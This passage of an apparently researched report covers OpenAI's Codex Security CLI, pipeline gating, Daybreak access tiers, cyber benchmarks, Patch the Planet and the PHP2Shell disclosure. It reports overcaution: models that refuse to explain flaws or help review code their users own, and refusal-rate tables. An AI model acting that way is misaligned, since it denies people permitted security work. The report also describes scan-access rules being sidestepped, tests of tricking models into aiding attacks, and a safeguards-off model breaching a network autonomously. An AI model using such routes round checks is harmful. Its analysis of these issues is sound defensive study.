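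The instructions may be the most useful part for outsiders. An OpenAI employee wrote on Hacker News that the team had used billions of tokens to refine them and hoped people would adapt them to their own work.

The program runs on the user's computer but sends the code it is analysing to a hosted model, which OpenAI has not published. A company that doesn't allow its code to leave its own systems therefore can't use the tool as supplied. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, called the release "distribution, not openness" and said that OpenAI had "open-sourced the client and kept the scanner", according to *OpenAI open sources Codex Security CLI for the merge path*.

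Officially, running a scan also required permission. OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* described the tool as a beta that "require[s] access", and journalists reported that only approved customers could run it. But people with ordinary subscriptions were running scans within days. The OpenAI employee told them they could sign in with a ChatGPT account or an API key, without registering for the company's cybersecurity scheme.

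By mid-August, users could also send a scan's requests to other providers. The documentation that Socket reproduces explains how to do this through OpenRouter, Fireworks or Amazon Bedrock, and one example uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September, OpenAI still stated that running scans required Codex Security access. The company would probably struggle to enforce this for someone who uses another company's model, since the licence lets that person change the program.

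So the description of a public wrapper around a locked scanner is out of date. OpenAI now mainly controls access to its own models, which are still the more valuable part if most of an agent's ability comes from the model, as the tests indicate.

### A check on every proposed change

Suppose a developer on the staff directory team proposes a second search form, which pastes the visitor's text into a database command just as the first one did. The team has a build pipeline, a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. One of its steps runs this command:

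```
npx @openai/codex-security scan . --diff origin/main \
  --fail-on-severity high --max-cost 5 --json
```

The first option limits the scan to code that differs from the main version. The second sets the severity at which the check fails, and the third stops the scan once its estimated cost passes $5.

The scan produces the same report and three data files as the plugin. The program rejects a scan that finishes without all four. It then returns an exit code, a number that determines the pipeline's next step. *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* (2026) gives a sample workflow with a response to each code.

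| Exit code | Meaning | Response in the sample workflow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scan finished and found nothing at or above the threshold | Allow the merge |
| 1 | The scan finished and found something at or above the threshold | Block the merge |
| 2 | The scan was incomplete or an error occurred | Ask a person to review |

The separate exit code for incomplete scans is a sensible precaution, because a scan that crashed halfway might otherwise look like a clean one. But many pipelines treat every code except 0 as a failure, so a team that wants a person to review incomplete scans has to add that rule itself.

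If the agent rates the new form's injection flaw high, the pipeline blocks the change. The team can export the findings in SARIF format for display in GitHub's code security pages, according to *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*. OpenAI's sample workflow gives the API key only to the step that runs the scan. Otherwise, a malicious change could include a "test" that reads the key and sends it to the attacker.

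The threshold is only as good as the severity ratings. The invoice flaw, which the agent found but rated low, would pass this check.

Developers can also install a check on their own computers that makes each commit wait for a scan. It blocks the commit if the scan fails or finds a high-severity flaw. A bulk scan works through a list of repositories, four at a time by default, and applies the cost limit to each attempt separately.

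A team that checks 200 changes a month with a $5 limit on each scan could spend about $1,000. By default, the tool uses GPT-5.6 Sol at a very high level of reasoning, but in Snyk's test a cheaper OpenAI model found a similar number of flaws for a small fraction of the price. The limit is an estimate, and requests already running when a scan reaches it can still finish at the customer's expense.

### Passing on the second try

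OpenAI acknowledges that scans of the same code with the same settings can give different results. This matters more when a pipeline uses the results to block or permit changes automatically, because no one reads the report first and allows for the variation.

Suppose a change contains a serious flaw, and each scan has a 60 per cent chance of reporting it. The flaw gets through the first check 40 per cent of the time. When the check does block the change, the developer can correct a typing mistake and upload the change again, which starts a new scan. The chance that at least one of three scans lets the flaw through is

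1 − 0.6³ = 78%

The developer may be acting in good faith, because someone who has seen false alarms vanish on a second run has a good reason to try again.

The team could instead require two clean scans. If the scans are independent, the flaw gets through only 16 per cent of the time (0.4²). But each check costs twice as much, and if a single scan wrongly blocks 3 per cent of harmless changes, two scans block 5.9 per cent. Scans by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real benefit would be smaller.

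*Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* argues that the severity threshold and a command that matches findings across scans together produce "a usable policy gate". This is partly right. The tool can keep a record of each repository's open findings, and a team could block a change until a person has closed every serious finding on that record, whatever the latest scan reports. Because pipelines usually start each run on a clean machine, the team would have to store the record elsewhere. This gate would stop developers from clearing a finding by rerunning the scan, but it would not address flaws that the first scan missed.

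The command-line tool can compare two scans and label findings as new, persisting, reopened, resolved or unknown. It does not count a missing finding as resolved if the later scan did not cover the relevant code. Even so, OpenAI warns that a finding's disappearance does not prove that anyone fixed it.

OpenAI recommends starting with advisory results, which developers see but which don't block anything. It gives the same advice for security reviews with ordinary Codex, telling teams to adjust the instructions and study the results before making the check compulsory. Ashley went further, saying Codex Security should become a blocking check only after OpenAI has shown that repeated scans are consistent enough.

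A team could do that itself, without waiting for OpenAI, by scanning 20 past changes five times each and counting how many get the same verdict every time. With a limit of $5 per scan, this would cost about $500 at most. Until then, a static analyser makes a better compulsory check, and the agent can comment on what the analyser misses.

### Failed scans and lost credits

Several of the first users had a more basic problem, and posted in the Hacker News discussion the output of scans that had failed after using up much of their allowance.

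- A scan of a small open-source library ran for 41 minutes and then stopped because OpenAI's filters had flagged the content as a possible cybersecurity risk. It used a quarter of the user's weekly credits.
- Another scan ran for 53 minutes and failed because the repository had changed in the meantime. It used half of a week's allowance on the Pro plan.
- A third hit a limit on tokens per minute, retried for about a minute and gave up. The user had spent about $13 and could not resume the scan.

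Users also complained that the program displayed almost nothing while it worked, so they could not tell a slow scan from a frozen one.

Some complaints changed as other people repeated them. According to the blog post *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, one person spent over $100 with a cost limit set, "and the limit was exceeded anyway". But in the original post, the user had set a limit of $100, and the scan stopped there without finishing. The limit had apparently worked, but the user had paid $100 for an incomplete result and didn't know whether a complete one would have cost $105 or $500. A different user reported losing over $100 worth of tokens to a refused scan. The blog post also repeats a claim that someone used five years of Pro allowance in five minutes, which was plainly a joke, since the person who made it went on to ask for a credit of 60 months.

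These posts can't show how often scans failed, because people whose scans worked had less reason to post. But the OpenAI employee acknowledged the problems, apologised, and confirmed that the tool could not yet resume a scan.

OpenAI corrected much of this quickly. The package had gone through 15 versions by 16 August, less than three weeks after its release. By then it showed each phase of a scan as it happened. If a deep scan reached its cost limit after the discovery phase, it also returned a partial report listing suspected flaws the agent had not yet validated. In September, OpenAI wrote that interrupted deep scans could resume without repeating finished work. It also told users not to treat the cost limit as a hard cap.

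### When the model won't explain a flaw

The refusals were harder to fix. One user wrote that, in the Codex app, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reported finding a vulnerability but refused to describe it. The OpenAI employee replied that switching to the command-line tool would not help, because it doesn't bypass the model's safeguards. Another user wanted to know whether some old code for checking digital signatures was safe to reuse. Codex Security refused at every step, and the user finished part of the review with ordinary Codex instead.

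This is absurd to a developer who owns the code. But suppose two people ask an agent to write an email address that logs in to Juice Shop as the administrator without the password. One runs a shop built on the same code and wants to confirm the flaw before repairing it. The other wants to break into that shop. They send the same words and code, and the correct answer is the same for both. Whether the answer does harm depends on who is asking and what that person will do with it, and neither fact is in the request.

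The command-line tool does not check who owns the code. Such a check would not rule out misuse, because anyone can download an open-source project, including people who want to attack its users.

OpenAI had described this difficulty before it launched Codex Security. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) noted that defensive and offensive work often depend on the same knowledge and techniques, and acknowledged that no system could fully prevent misuse without badly hindering defenders. The company responded by seeking to learn more about the people making requests.

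Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working attack and 10 of them are criminals. If their requests are identical, a filter based only on the requests has to refuse everyone or no one. If the company instead checks identities, it might approve 700 of the 990 honest users and one criminal. This is a large improvement, but the company still refuses 290 honest users, and the approved criminal gets full use of the model. The company therefore also has to monitor what approved users do.

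The honest users who miss out are likely to be those with little evidence of who they are. A freelance developer in the Hacker News discussion thought applying was a lot of trouble for someone with tiny projects. A commenter who identified as the lead maintainer of Vim, a widely used text editor, had applied twice to OpenAI's separate scheme for open-source maintainers and received no reply.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak Blue and Red

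OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would offer vetted defenders different levels of access, and launched the scheme early in 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users got general-purpose models that refused fewer security requests.

OpenAI then offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, first as a preview that differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less often. On 22 June, it released a full version that it had also trained to be better at security work. OpenAI still recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for most defenders and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for people doing more advanced, authorised work, under closer monitoring.

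On 10 August, OpenAI divided the scheme into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for staging test attacks and writing exploits, which are code that uses a vulnerability to do something the software should prevent. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

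OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference for requests like these because the model itself still refuses them. OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty, so Blue may still help with ordinary work despite the results in the table. For example, it should remove filters like the one that stopped the 41-minute scan.

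One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is to separate defensive requests from malicious ones. The request was for a complete program that bypasses the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. A company's security team might want this to test whether its laptops would detect a theft, and a thief would want it to take over people's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and the other models refused.

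OpenAI's rules at the end of November depend on the model as well as the level of access.

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
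| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. OpenAI says individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, and that it may still turn them down. In August, OpenAI wrote that approved individuals could have either level, but now only businesses can apply for Red.

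After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects before they can use it. In the Codex app, each user also has to turn it on, because it is off by default. Users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to their customers. Security companies that want to build the models into their products have to join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes.

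These rules put independent researchers at a disadvantage. Someone with individual Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Sol, and cannot apply for broader access. OpenAI now presents this kind of access as mainly for work outside its Codex plugin, but it has not promised that scans inside the plugin will never be refused.

### How capable the restricted models are

In June, OpenAI published three scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside those of the general-purpose GPT-5.5.

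| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known vulnerabilities | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into exploits that run an attacker's code | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |

The specialised model improved most over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, where it scored about 50% higher. That is also the task closest to a real attack, which helps explain why OpenAI restricted access to the model. OpenAI did not report how many tasks GPT-5.5 refused, so some of the gain may come from the specialised model's greater willingness to attempt the tasks rather than from greater skill.

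Newer general-purpose models have since surpassed these scores. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

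Tests that use known flaws can overstate a model's ability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but the model may also have seen the older ones in training.

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported the most striking result, which came from Zero Energy, its simulation of a company's network. In earlier simulations, the designers had planted weaknesses for the model to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that this network had no planted route and that its design had been through a security review. The model therefore had to find a way in that the designers did not know about.

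GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the command-line tool's default model, never succeeded.

The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A well-defended company would be harder to attack. Still, the model did the same thing all 12 times, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

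Members of the public can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with its safeguards on, and these have become stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, and a real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore also tracks behaviour across conversations and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts the company considers risky.

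### How widely to share them

OpenAI argues that access should be wide because attackers will get these abilities anyway and defenders need them first. In June it wrote that such capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", because every hospital, factory and government office depends on software that somebody has to repair. In August it conceded that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, but considered wide access for defenders important enough to accept those risks.

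A British government trial suggests that ordinary organisations can use these tools well. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that nine public bodies spent £13,000 on tokens in a month and identified 407 weaknesses, or about £32 each. Some were already known and under control, but others were new and critical. The departments fixed all the critical ones.

Refusals may also push defenders to other models. Several people in the Hacker News discussion said they had switched, or planned to switch, to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI cannot control how people use such models and gets no warning if someone using one is planning an attack.

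The argument for tight access starts from the fact that attackers and defenders use the same techniques. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI warned that advanced models should strengthen security "rather than lower barriers to misuse". In August 2026, the company delayed Astra after safety tests showed that the model had reached what OpenAI classes as critical hacking ability. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for similar reasons, to give the owners of important software time to fix flaws first.

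How much this helps depends on how long the delay lasts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that downloadable models matched the best restricted models from four months earlier, but were about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. The AI Security Institute cautions that these gaps do not predict how soon downloadable models will match the latest jumps in ability.

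A few months is enough time to repair a browser that updates itself, but not the many systems whose owners take a year to install a patch. Restricting the strongest models therefore makes sense only if the right defenders can use them during those months. OpenAI's separate access levels are reasonable in principle, since finding and repairing flaws requires less dangerous help than building a complete attack. Their weakness is that people outside large organisations wait a long time for access. Volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on, and as individuals they can't apply for the level that covers OpenAI's newest models.

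## Getting fixes accepted: OpenAI's own code and Patch the Planet

If OpenAI's agent finds a flaw in the company's own code, a manager can tell an engineer to drop other work, review the patch and deploy it the same day. With open-source software, OpenAI can only offer a patch to maintainers, who may be busy or disagree with it. Even if they accept it, users still have to install the new version. OpenAI has published results for both kinds of code.

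### Early findings inside OpenAI

In its March launch post, OpenAI mentioned two flaws that early versions of the agent had found in the company's own systems. One was a server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests, for example to an internal machine that trusts the server. The other was a critical flaw in the separation of customers' accounts. Flaws of this kind can let one customer reach another's data.

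OpenAI's security team patched these and many other issues within hours. By contrast, the Gogs project published its advisory on the recovery-code flaw six months after OpenAI reported it.

### The security sprint and the Defense Factory

In 2026, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" and assigned more than 250 people from several parts of the company to find and fix vulnerabilities in over 100 service areas. OpenAI published the resulting method in September as the Defense Factory. It has five steps:

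1. **Inventory.** Agents combine cloud records, deployment settings and ownership data to list what the company runs, which code is behind each public address and which team is responsible for it.
2. **Discovery.** Agents scan the code and add existing reports from other tools to the same pool.
3. **Dynamic validation.** Agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a disposable copy of the service, and merge duplicates.
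4. **Ownership.** Agents send each confirmed flaw to the team that can fix it.
5. **Verified remediation.** Codex writes and tests a patch, people review it, and somebody checks the repaired service after deployment.

The inventory could prevent mistakes like the low rating for the invoice flaw, because it includes the hosting configuration. Validation is also stricter than in the plugin, since a finding counts as validated only if an agent has reproduced it.

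OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but this is weak evidence that the agent is effective. Teams had gathered existing findings into a shared backlog and started on urgent problems before the inventory was ready, so they probably already knew about some of the 53. OpenAI also did not say how many urgent issues remained open.

The other published results cover the later steps.

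| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings identified as duplicates | 37% |
| Findings reproduced in a running service | 19.5% |
| False positives after dynamic validation | 0.81% |
| Ownership assignments that teams accepted | 90.6% |
| Fixes that OpenAI had to roll back | 0.53% |

If the first two percentages refer to the same 1,000 findings and the agents removed duplicates first, then 370 findings were duplicates, 195 were reproduced in a test, and 435 were neither. Some of the 435 were presumably false alarms, but others may have been real flaws in services that the agents could not start properly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to learn to distinguish findings that did not reproduce from tests that could not run. The false positive rate of 0.81 per cent most likely applies only to the 195, which would mean one or two false alarms among them. It does not measure how many real flaws the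 agents set aside.

A rollback rate of 0.53 per cent means OpenAI withdrew about one fix in 190. Engineers usually roll back a change because it breaks something, so the rate is a better measure of side effects than of whether the fixes removed the vulnerabilities.

Follow-up checks also found that some patches OpenAI had merged were not yet running on all its servers. Suppose the staff directory team merges its repair on Monday, but 3 of its 20 servers keep running last week's version. The issue tracker lists the flaw as closed, but an attacker who reaches one of those three servers can still read the whole table. In response, OpenAI retested more deployed fixes. It did not let agents reopen issues automatically, because a failed retest might only mean that a deployment was late.

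OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a slide deck for other companies, proposes a six-week version of the sprint in which managers pause lower-priority projects and assign people to the work. According to the deck, agents at Ramp, a finance software company, found, validated and patched about 100 issues in six days, and people reviewed the changes. Unlike most open-source projects, companies can do this because they pay their reviewers and can change their priorities.

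### Why maintainers object to weak reports

In June, OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on how few people maintain open-source software. In 94 per cent of the widely used projects in the study, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. SiliconANGLE (2026) concluded that sending such small teams more AI-generated bug reports adds to their backlog without making the software safer.

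Alexandre Daubois, who helps sort security reports for PHP, writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that the team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October. In the same period it closed 106 reports, about seven for every CVE, because they did not describe a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or could not be reproduced. The team still had a backlog.

We can't calculate a false positive rate from these numbers, because a duplicate may describe a real flaw and several reports may lead to one CVE. But duplicates still take time to review, and so does unchecked model output. According to Daubois, ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. If we assume a modest two hours per report, one person would have needed more than five working weeks to review all 106.

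Daniel Stenberg of curl had a similar experience with Anthropic's unreviewed reports. Neither complaint is about AI itself, and Daubois welcomes AI-written reports if the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it. The most useful ones explain which input an attacker controls and what the attacker gains, but senders often leave this out. The PHP team also uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red models to check claims and group reports with the same cause, though a person makes every decision.

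The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) supports this view. A foundation engineer scanned PHP projects with AI and focused on producing working demonstrations of each problem, which the maintainers then assessed. Nearly all the maintainers were supportive, and the engineer had only one negative exchange. However, many had asked for the help, so they were probably more welcoming than maintainers who receive unexpected reports.

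### From free scans to free engineers

At first, OpenAI mainly offered tools to open-source projects. In October 2025, it promised free Aardvark scans to selected non-commercial projects. In March 2026, it began admitting maintainers to Codex for OSS, which provides free ChatGPT accounts, code review and Codex Security. The developers of vLLM, software for running language models, had already used Codex Security to find and patch flaws as part of their normal work.

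Free tools help maintainers who have time to run them and read the results. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched on 22 June, also provides people to help maintainers. OpenAI's main partner is Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that assigned its entire security research organisation to the first round. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability reporting schemes, and the security company Calif help sort and disclose findings and search for more vulnerabilities.

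Each project starts with a conversation about what the maintainers want, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Engineers then search for flaws with Codex Security and OpenAI's cyber models. Before reporting a flaw, they reproduce the evidence, compare it with the project's security rules, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They also write patches if the maintainers want them. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

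OpenAI said its models are good at finding flaws but "also produce a high volume of false positives". In March, it had presented automatic validation as the main solution. Patch the Planet adds a human reviewer, which costs much more per finding.

### The first five days

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an initial week of work on 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. The engineers submitted 64 pull requests, and the projects merged 37 (58 per cent). They also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which maintainers had closed with a fix when the post appeared. The totals exclude most of the reports sent through private channels.

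Many of the pull requests did not repair a vulnerability. At python.org, the engineers added an automatic check for insecure build scripts. For RustCrypto, a set of cryptography libraries, they contributed new features as well as fixes. Trail of Bits suggested that its best contributions were "not even bug or security fixes". Such work may prevent future flaws, but readers cannot count the 37 merged pull requests as 37 repaired vulnerabilities.

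A count of accepted Trail of Bits patches can also be too low, because it misses fixes that maintainers write themselves. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. In one of them, the library checked the size of incoming data only after storing it in memory, so an attacker could fill the memory. The aiohttp maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves, seven of them within five hours.

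The engineers also built testing tools that projects can keep. With GPT-5.5-Cyber, they set up a fuzzing system for zlib, a widely used compression library, in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that the same work would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. OpenAI gave the figure as "at least several weeks" in its announcement.

The company found that, without explicit guidance, the models tended to rate every finding critical. The maintainers of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, had written a threat model, which describes what their software does and does not protect against. False positives fell sharply once the models used it. Other maintainers can therefore reduce false positives from AI tools by publishing a threat model, though this adds to the work of the same few people.

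### Counting accepted patches

OpenAI and Trail of Bits have since published larger totals. The summer figures come from an earlier version of OpenAI's Daybreak home page, the autumn figures from a newer version, and the latest from Trail of Bits' project site.

| | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases | 41 | 65 | 72 |
| Issues found | 858 | 1,885 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 263 | 661 | 679 |
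| Patches accepted | 143 | 458 | 472 |
| Accepted, as a share of patches | 54% | 69% | 70% |
| Accepted, as a share of issues | 17% | 24% | 23% |

The last row is calculated as if each accepted patch fixed one issue. On that basis, maintainers had accepted patches for 17 per cent of the issues in the summer. The true share is lower if some patches only add tests or new features, and could be higher if single patches fixed several issues. The table may also leave out fixes that maintainers wrote themselves, like those in aiohttp.

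Of the 679 patches in Trail of Bits' latest count, maintainers have accepted 472 and 207 are still open. Trail of Bits lists none as rejected, but it may remove rejected patches from the tally. Maintainers may leave a patch open even if they have found nothing wrong with it. They may be refusing other changes until a release is out, or they may agree that the flaw exists but want to fix it differently. Someone who maintains a project at weekends may not have read the patch yet.

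Maintainers' comments on the project site are very positive. One wrote that the findings were all correct and that the patches needed only minor changes. Another, also pleased, wrote that it would take a while to get through all the findings. Trail of Bits chose the comments and does not name the maintainers, so the comments can't show what maintainers typically think.

The number of issues without a patch has more than doubled, from 595 in the summer to 1,376 in the latest count. Between the last two counts, the engineers found 170 more issues but wrote only 18 more patches. That gap may partly reflect the seven new codebases, since engineers look for issues before they fix them, but it still supports OpenAI's statement in June that patching had become the bottleneck. Two thirds of Patch the Planet's issues have no patch, even though it pays experts to write fixes and works only with projects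 that want them.

Even so, the share of issues with an accepted patch is about twice the 12 per cent in Anthropic's ledger. The projects' willingness to take part probably explains some of the difference.

### Disclosure without a fixed deadline

While a project works on a fix, whoever found the flaw has to decide how long to keep it secret. Many security researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish the details whether or not a fix exists. OpenAI decided against a fixed deadline in the policy it announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025).

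Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each report before OpenAI sends it privately. OpenAI normally publishes only with the consent of the maintainer or company responsible for the software. It may publish without consent if, for example, there is credible evidence of attacks, it cannot reach the maintainer, or the maintainer has not acted "with appropriate diligence".

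When OpenAI introduced Aardvark, it said that rigid disclosure deadlines can pressure developers and that it expected to find more and more bugs. The concern about deadlines is fair for small projects. If an AI tool reports 40 real flaws in a project on the same day, a 90-day deadline gives the maintainers a little over two days for each one. They might rush out bad fixes, or miss the deadline and have the remaining flaws published while users are still exposed.

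The argument for deadlines is that secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the flaw, and more than one party had found the OpenSSL key-file flaw before it was fixed. In another case, OpenAI found a Firefox flaw, which Mozilla fixed two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new attacks. OpenAI says the fix led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If that is right, several teams had probably built attacks on the same flaw, and criminals could have done so too.

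A deadline also gives a slow company a reason to act, and once a flaw is public, users can at least turn off the affected feature. Under a 90-day rule, the recovery-code flaw in Gogs would have become public in early November 2025, three months before the actual advisory. Site owners could then have stopped relying on two-factor authentication alone, but attackers would have learned about the flaw at the same time.

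OpenAI's exceptions could have a similar effect to a deadline, but nobody outside OpenAI can predict when it will use them. Its policy also treats volunteers and large software companies alike, although large companies have far less excuse for delay. It would be better for OpenAI and the maintainers to agree on a disclosure date for each report and extend it if the maintainers are making progress. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's private advisories have no field for a disclosure date, so the two sides have to settle it themselves.

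### The PHP emergency

PHP is an example of how hard this can be even when everyone agrees to keep a secret. By common estimates, about 70 per cent of websites use PHP. On 21 October 2026, the project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell. Both could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server.

PHP limits how much memory each request may use. In the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, a request that hit this limit at a particular moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid. In some common setups, an attacker could exploit this before any of the website's own code ran. In the second, similar flaw, CVE-2026-109619, PHP could keep pointing to memory from an earlier request after a fatal error and use it again while handling the next request.

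According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed early signs of the first flaw in 2024. The security team considered several repairs, but each one risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash a server or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, and the team needed consensus, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

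On 30 July 2026, Calif began auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet. Twelve days later, it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. On 24 August, Wiz, a cloud security company, reported another way to exploit the flaw. According to OpenAI, AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

That is a success for the agents, although a person had seen the first signs two years earlier. The models provided proof of the danger, which the PHP team had lacked. Until August, the team could reasonably put other problems first, but after that everyone who worked on security at the foundation made the repair their top priority.

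The repair took 71 days from Calif's report, even with work on weekends and around the clock near the end. A 90-day disclosure deadline would therefore have made no difference after August. It might have helped in 2024, but the project's own developer had noticed the problem, so no outside researcher was waiting to publish it.

### When word gets out early

The project planned to release the fixes on 22 October and had given them in advance to companies that distribute PHP. The confidential information then became public in stages.

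- **17 October:** Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- **20 October:** The two CVE numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes a person who had not known about any restrictions. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after the company deleted it.
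- **21 October:** Chainguard, a company that supplies secure software packages, released the fix to its customers early. The PHP project then released it to everyone at 13:40 UTC, a day ahead of schedule.

An early leak helps attackers even if it contains no instructions. Once they know which part of a program has a serious flaw, they can use an AI model to search a much smaller area. A patch reveals even more, because they can compare the old and new versions to see exactly what changed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the foundation's statement that the video "accelerated development" of attacks. The foundation examined several attacks that circulated that evening but found none that worked.

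Chainguard's decision was controversial. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified releasing the fix. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) argued that those reports did not hold up. The attempt Amazon recorded gives Lorenc's concern some support but doesn't settle the matter. Chainguard's release protected its own customers and let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited. If attacks had really begun, it would have been best to speed up the release for all users, as the PHP project was already doing.

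After its release, the fix still had to reach websites. Most PHP users depend on a hosting company or an operating system supplier to package the new version, and someone then has to install it, whereas a browser can update itself overnight. One volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages after the project moved the release forward, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). InfoQ reported that website operators spent the day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the package and how to tell whether it had worked. Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline.

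Many servers may never get the fix. A VirusTotal analysis, which Greig cites, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 per cent, used old versions that the PHP project no longer repairs. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might not receive a patch.

Accounts of the damage conflict. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that website owners had largely avoided a wave of mass attacks. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) referred to an exploit that "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted, which suggests the damage was not widespread. Whittaker's account is more likely to be right, but quiet break-ins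 may go unnoticed for months.

On 23 October, someone published details of another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the project was still preparing a fix four weeks later. The November release repaired seven critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. One of the repairs completed an October fix that had left part of PHP2Shell open, even though several expert teams had worked on the October fix for ten weeks. Maintainers therefore have good reason not to merge a security patch just because its tests pass.

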